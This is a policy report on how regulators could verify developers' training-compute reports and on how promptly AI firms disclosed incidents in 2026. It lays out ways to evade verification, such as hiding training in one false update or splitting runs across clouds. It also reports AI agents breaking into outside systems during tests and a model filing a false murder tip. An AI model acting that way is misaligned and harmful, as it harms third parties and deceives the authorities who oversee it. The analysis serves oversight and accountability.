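Training consists of many small updates to the parameters. For each update, the system records a code for the data. It also records codes for the parameters and the optimiser state (the extra figures that the training program carries from one update to the next), both before and after the update. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or rewrite a record without breaking the chain. Once the system has recorded an update, it uses a hash of the record to decide whether to repeat that update and compare the results. The developer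 doesn't know in advance which updates the system will repeat, so it can't cheat only on the others.

Hashing billions of parameters after every update would be slow, so the system first multiplies each block of parameters by a fixed random matrix to produce a smaller summary. An attacker who wants to change parameters without changing the summary must alter many of them at once, which makes a spot check of a single parameter more likely to find a change.

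Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. At the largest size, recording and checking made training take up to 19 percent longer and use up to 11 percent more memory. By repeating 1 percent of updates, the system detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty whenever there was enough of it to meaningfully corrupt a model. The 2023 test could not reliably detect added data. Liu and Sharma also tried to change a finished model's behaviour without changing its summary, and the system detected the attempts they reported.

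A 19 percent delay would add about 20 days to the 107-day run in the running example. Shavit argued that developers would accept a 1 percent overhead much more easily than a 20 percent one, so a commercial developer might well resist this system. The largest experiments used only two chips, and the delay on a cluster of thousands could be larger or smaller.

The system relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's computers, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge or alter it. That may be reasonable for academic researchers, but an AI company with skilled engineers and full control of its machines would have a better chance of breaking the program. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, could remove the need for this assumption. Liu and Sharma consider existing versions too slow, and cite one that takes just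 under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

The experiments also spread the false data evenly through the run. If the system repeats 1 percent of updates and recognises every false one it repeats, its chance of missing all of them is 37 percent when there are 100 false updates and less than 1 percent when there are 459. But a developer that put all its undeclared training into one false update would apparently go undetected 99 percent of the time. A regulator could look for a sudden jump in the parameters, as Choi and colleagues did, or for a long gap between records.

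The certificate also does not cover what happened before recording began. A developer could secretly train a model with 8 x 10^24 FLOP, load it as the starting point and record only the rest. Shavit's rule on random starting parameters would prevent this for new models, but would not help when a developer has a legitimate reason to start from an existing one.

If the developer revealed its training program, a regulator could calculate the compute for each update and multiply by the number of updates. The result would omit other compute that EU law counts, such as compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer later discarded.

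| Work | What the developer records | Largest model tested | Extra cost | What may escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Codes stored on chips and a training transcript | None | Not measured | Runs on chips without the firmware |
| Choi and colleagues | Data, settings and checkpoints | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining | Modest amounts of extra data in a few segments |
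| Liu and Sharma | Codes for every update | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Training before recording began, or a forged checking program |

### Challenge windows

A challenge window is a period in which someone may dispute a claim before it becomes final. If nobody objects, the claim stands, so the regulator does not have to check every report in full. Liu and Sharma use "challenge" differently, to mean the repetition of an update, which happens automatically rather than on request.

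Settling a dispute about a long computation can take little computation if both sides first narrow down where their results diverge. If a developer and a challenger have each carried out the same million updates and reached different results, they can compare their parameters at the halfway point. If these match, the error is in the second half, and if they differ, it is in the first. After 20 rounds of halving, only one update remains, and a referee can repeat it. Chips introduce small random differences even between honest runs, so the referee would need an agreed margin of error.

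This method is difficult to use because the challenger must first repeat the whole run. Choi and colleagues suggest a variation for future research that avoids this. The regulator picks a suspicious segment, and the developer retrains it on its own chips, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. The regulator then picks a smaller segment, and they repeat the process until the segment is small enough for the regulator to check itself. For a segment of 1,000 updates, the developer could save a checkpoint every 100 updates, then every ten, then after each one. If every round took a week, the window would have to allow at least three weeks for the dispute, plus time to find the suspicious segment.

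A challenge window is useful only if someone can mount a challenge, which requires the data, parameters and training code, suitable chips, and a reason to spend money on the check. A regulator with 64 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation would need about 50 days to repeat 1 percent of the running example. Competitors have the chips and a motive, but no developer would willingly give them its data. A former employee may know where to look but no longer have access.

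That leaves the regulator, or an auditor it appoints, to check the log. Shavit suggests that the two sides use a chip cluster that both trust and that is disconnected from outside networks, so that the developer's secrets can't leak. The law should start the challenge window only when the challenger gets access to the log. Otherwise a developer could file a code, withhold the log and wait for the window to end. If no qualified person has examined the log, the absence of a challenge is not evidence that it is accurate. A legislature could require an auditor to repeat a random sample of the run before any report becomes final.

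### Checks from outside the record

Other companies may hold evidence that the developer can't edit. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators estimate compute themselves from a run's energy use and compare the result with the developer's two estimates. If each chip in the running example used 1.4 kilowatts, the planned 78 days would have required about 7.9 gigawatt-hours of electricity and the actual 107 days about 10.8. A meter for the building would show the difference, unless other work there obscured it.

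Erben and colleagues think regulators could easily introduce such comparisons, but they warn that the figures still come from the developer. A careful fraudster can therefore pass the check by submitting false figures that are consistent with each other.

Cloud companies' records are more independent. They show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected, because the companies need this for billing and maintenance. In the running example, a cloud company would have billed for about 7.7 million chip-hours, compared with 5.6 million in the plan, so the regulator could see that the run had grown. It could not calculate the exact compute without knowing the utilisation, so Erben and colleagues treat these records mainly as an upper limit on compute.

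They also point out that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments to demand the records. Until then, they suggest a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. A regulator could encourage this by offering an earlier closing date to developers that supply the records. This would be less useful for a developer that owns its data centres or belongs to the same group as its cloud company.

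To find undeclared training runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify large customers, as banks must. The companies might collect information on who owns each customer and why it wants the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold.

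Customers can avoid such a system by splitting their work. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that used 5.8 x 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. If a company divided the running example equally among four cloud companies, each would see only 2.75 x 10^24 FLOP. Splitting used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but start-ups have now trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models. Cloud companies would have to share information with each other to detect this splitting.

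Software can also classify customers' computing jobs by their power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody had systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. Software this accurate could still raise many false alarms. If one job in 100 is AI training and the software is right 95 percent of the time about every kind of job, only about 16 percent of the jobs it flags will be AI training.

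Employees may know about a run that no cloud company can see, and Erben and colleagues list whistleblower protection as a possible way to verify compute. Commitments would make some leaks more useful. If an employee supplied a log and secret number that produced the filed code, the developer could not plausibly dismiss the log as a forgery. If the employee revealed a run that the developer had never declared, the regulator would have no code to compare it with and would need chip or cloud records to confirm the story. An early closing date would favour the developer in both cases, since employees may not speak until they have left the company.

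### What regulators can use now

In April 2026, Ansari used published research to rate 20 hardware-related methods, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table gives the ratings for the methods most relevant to training-run reports.

| Method | Error it could expose | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Reported total too low | Usable now | No coverage of developers' own data centres |
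| Power monitoring | Large undeclared run | Usable now for rough detection | Can't distinguish training from other heavy computing |
| Physical inspection | Undeclared chips, tampering | Usable now | Needs many inspectors and isn't continuous |
| Customer identification | Undeclared run on rented chips | Near-term | Customers can split work among companies |
| Proof of training | False transcript | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |
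| Compute meters on chips | Reported total too low | Needs research | No working prototype |

The rating for proof of training came five months before Liu and Sharma's experiments. Their results are a reason for more optimism about small models, but they tested the method on two chips, which doesn't show that it is ready for a training run on thousands.

A reliable meter on each chip would come closest to settling disputes about total compute. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into widespread use. If development began in April 2026, regulators could not rely on such meters until between late 2031 and 2034. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but the company built them to help engineers find faults, and a determined developer could interfere with them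 through the firmware.

Ansari argues that hardware checks on companies don't have to be impossible to defeat, as long as cheating costs more than complying. By that standard, even the existing counters could be useful. A regulator could ask developers to save the readings during a run and include them in the log they commit to. A developer that wanted to report a false total would then also have to falsify the readings before knowing which other records the regulator would compare them with.

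## How promptly AI developers have made disclosures since 2025

AI developers send their training-run notifications to the European Commission in confidence, so the public can't tell whether any arrived on time. The public can see how the same companies handle other disclosures, such as summaries of their training data, documents about their models and reports of accidents. These records show how long a company took to find a problem and how long it then took to report it, but not whether anyone has filed a false compute total. They also leave out every incident that a company has hidden or hasn't found.

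### What is public about EU notifications

Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. Even a complete list would not show whether developers had notified the Commission on time, because the two-week period starts when a developer learns that its model will cross the threshold. To check whether a developer met the deadline, the public would need the date of its notification and some evidence of when it learned this.

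The European Commission says that its AI Office has received information from developers since 2025, alongside its technical talks with them. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that the duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could investigate or fine developers for breaching them. A developer that notified the Commission late during that year therefore faced no immediate penalty.

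The Commission has since become better equipped to find missing notifications. It added 38 people to the AI Office and opened a confidential channel for AI company employees to report violations, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

Outsiders would also struggle to work out which developers should have filed. The leading American companies generally don't publish the number of parameters or training tokens for their closed models, so outsiders can't use the architecture-based formula, though they can try the hardware-based one. If news reports and satellite images suggest that a developer trained a 2026 model on 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 60 to 120 days, at 20 to 60 percent utilisation, the total could be anywhere from about 5 x 10^25 to 6 x 10^26 FLOP.

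That range is enough to show that the model is above the EU threshold, but not whether it passed the 10^26 operations in California's law. It is far too wide to test a filed figure against the Commission's 30 percent margin. The estimate also assumes that the chips spent the whole period training one model. A strong score on public tests isn't conclusive either, since better algorithms or a larger teacher model can produce it with less compute. Outsiders can identify the most obvious candidates for notification, but a model near 10^25 FLOP could fall on either side of the EU threshold.

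### Missing training-data summaries

Training-data summaries are easier to check because the AI Act requires developers to publish them. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five summaries that were available by March 2026, seven months after the duty began. Four met the law's standard, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and Swiss AI's Apertus, but the one for Microsoft's Phi did not.

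Blankvoort and colleagues found no training data summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had put a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. Small research teams had managed to write adequate summaries, so the work was probably not the obstacle. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the large companies were using the year without enforcement to reveal as little as possible to the public and competitors.

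Some of the missing summaries may have been for older models, whose deadline was extended to August 2027. But the extension doesn't cover models released since August 2025, and the leading companies replace their models often.

The Commission asked about the summaries within weeks of gaining its powers, in its first formal requests for information. Mondaq dates these requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. The companies without summaries had also stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks, according to Mondaq, and they had to explain how they comply with copyright law.

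The Commission did not at first name the companies that received its requests for information. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the companies the Commission had questioned, in connection with attacks by their models. The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, according to the news site Arab48, which noted that a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. It is unclear what the Commission has decided since.

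The summaries are the closest public evidence of how developers treat a filing duty that carries no penalty, and the largest companies complied poorly. They are an imperfect guide to compute notifications, which stay confidential, whereas a published summary may help competitors and people suing over copyright. Developers therefore have less reason to withhold a notification, at least until the extra duties it triggers become expensive.

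Companies publish some documents regularly when they choose the timing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the company issues a system card, a document about a model's behaviour and risks, with each release, and a risk report every three to six months. A release gives the company a date to work towards, but an accident does not, and the company may not know that one has happened.

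### Incidents in 2026

In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had interfered with other organisations' computer systems during tests or training. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI's agents broke into it between 11 and 13 July, according to the company's technical report. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

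That announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, the earliest from April. The tests asked Claude to break into fictional targets and told it that it had no internet access. Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic.

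Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. It had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each privately briefed the European Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them.

OpenAI was slower to report what its model had done in Australia. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), an unreleased model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its training records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI had logged the breach internally by 12 August. OpenAI told the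 government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so the government was responsible for some of the later delay.

On 18 July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, claiming that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic was having the model make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police page for tips. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the company's instructions prohibited the model from creating accounts or entering personal data but did not rule out submitting forms. The police system treated the tip as spam, so no investigator received it.

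On 28 September, Anthropic discovered that its AI model had submitted a false homicide tip, and it notified the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the police published the story on the morning of 9 October, before Anthropic released its own report. Anthropic had also found that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, but the department processed none of them.

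A blank cell in the table means that the date or reason is unclear.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected or the government | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-ins at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | A review that began after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face |
| Google: incident in a test | May | | | Google confirmed it in September |
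| Anthropic: visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | |
| OpenAI: Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | A review that began after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | | Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July |
| Anthropic: false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | |

### Why the disclosures took so long

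By the companies' own accounts, most of the delay came before they knew what had happened. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days, and Anthropic had known about it for the last nine of those days. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Anthropic took about three months to find the first of its break-ins and three days to start notifying the victims.

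Detection was slow even though the companies already had the evidence. Anthropic's review found in two days what nobody had noticed since April, and the company concedes that it and Irregular could have examined the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Nobody had looked carefully enough until a competitor's public scandal gave them a reason to. The illustrative model of concealment assumed a steady rate of discovery, but in 2026 discoveries came in bursts after that scandal, so a report that closed in June would not have been subject to a review that began in July.

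There is less evidence of concealment. The police chronology shows only nine days between discovery and notice, although TRT Haber, a Turkish news outlet, accused Anthropic of hiding the false tip for more than two months. The police more fairly complained of a two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" the incident.

The discovery dates come from the companies, though, and a company that wanted to hide a delay could give a later one. In a follow-up letter that the Office of Rep. Casar published, members of Congress again asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic's answer to their first letter had not addressed the question. If an engineer saw strange traffic in May and didn't report it, the three-day response would seem much less prompt.

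The table is also biased towards companies that eventually disclosed what had happened. Outsiders can sometimes catch a company that doesn't disclose an attack on a website, because the attack leaves traces outside the company. For example, The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* mentions that the research lab Transluce recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that apparently belonged to OpenAI. Outsiders are less likely to detect an undeclared training run, because it has no victim who might notice it.

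OpenAI may have taken 29 days partly because it needed to investigate. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests that it had waited to learn more. But Anthropic was still investigating when it contacted the organisations its models had attacked, so a company doesn't need four weeks to send a first warning.

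The lack of a clear deadline is a more convincing explanation for the Medicare delay. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, citing the Guardian, reports that Kwon said OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly. A rule specifying whom to notify and within how many days would have forced someone at the company to take responsibility for doing so. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI now promises to notify people immediately and would support mandatory reporting. However, no similar company had a binding deadline for a similar breach, so nobody can measure how much difference one would have made.

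The deadline would also have to start from the right event. Anthropic's disclosure in the Philadelphia case, nine days after it found out, would have met California's 15-day limit for serious incidents but missed New York's 72-hour limit, though it is doubtful that either law covers a false tip. Both limits start when the company discovers or determines that an incident occurred, so neither would have affected the 72 days before Anthropic found out.

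Slow detection should matter less for the main figure in a training-run report, which a developer ought to know within days of finishing the run. Errors that nobody is looking for, such as one team forgetting to count synthetic data that another team generated, are more like these incidents. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may find incidents more than a year old. A developer that reviewed its old compute totals as thoroughly might also find errors after a year, when a 12-month deadline for corrections would already have made them permanent.

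### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

On 9 October, the day the Philadelphia case became public, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called notification "not optional" and warned that the government would not tolerate delay. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

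The statement does not define an incident or specify whether "immediately" means after the event or after the company discovers it. In the Philadelphia case, those dates are 72 days apart. Curi and colleagues also found it unclear how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. The statement cites national security and a memorandum of understanding with the companies, but no law that requires them to report.

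That memorandum appears to be the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. It suggests only that turning these into law may make sense "over time". A company that reports late may therefore anger the government without breaking a federal reporting rule, though it could still break a state one.

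The Force also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with both the affected organisations and the public. Anthropic had notified each agency but left the organisations' names out of its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A reporting rule would have to treat these audiences differently, because the owner of a vulnerable website needs the details at once, while the public can reasonably wait until the owner has fixed the site.

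The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches and similar problems. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

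On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed the first dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies committed to form an internal team by 31 December 2026, and by the same date to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for stopping models from accessing outside systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

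None of those dates is a deadline for reporting an incident, so companies' only guidance on timing is still the word "immediately." The auditors could do more to shorten the delays, since most of the delay in 2026 came before anyone had read the logs. But their job under the accord is to monitor model safety, and the agreed dates do not require them to check how much compute a training run used.
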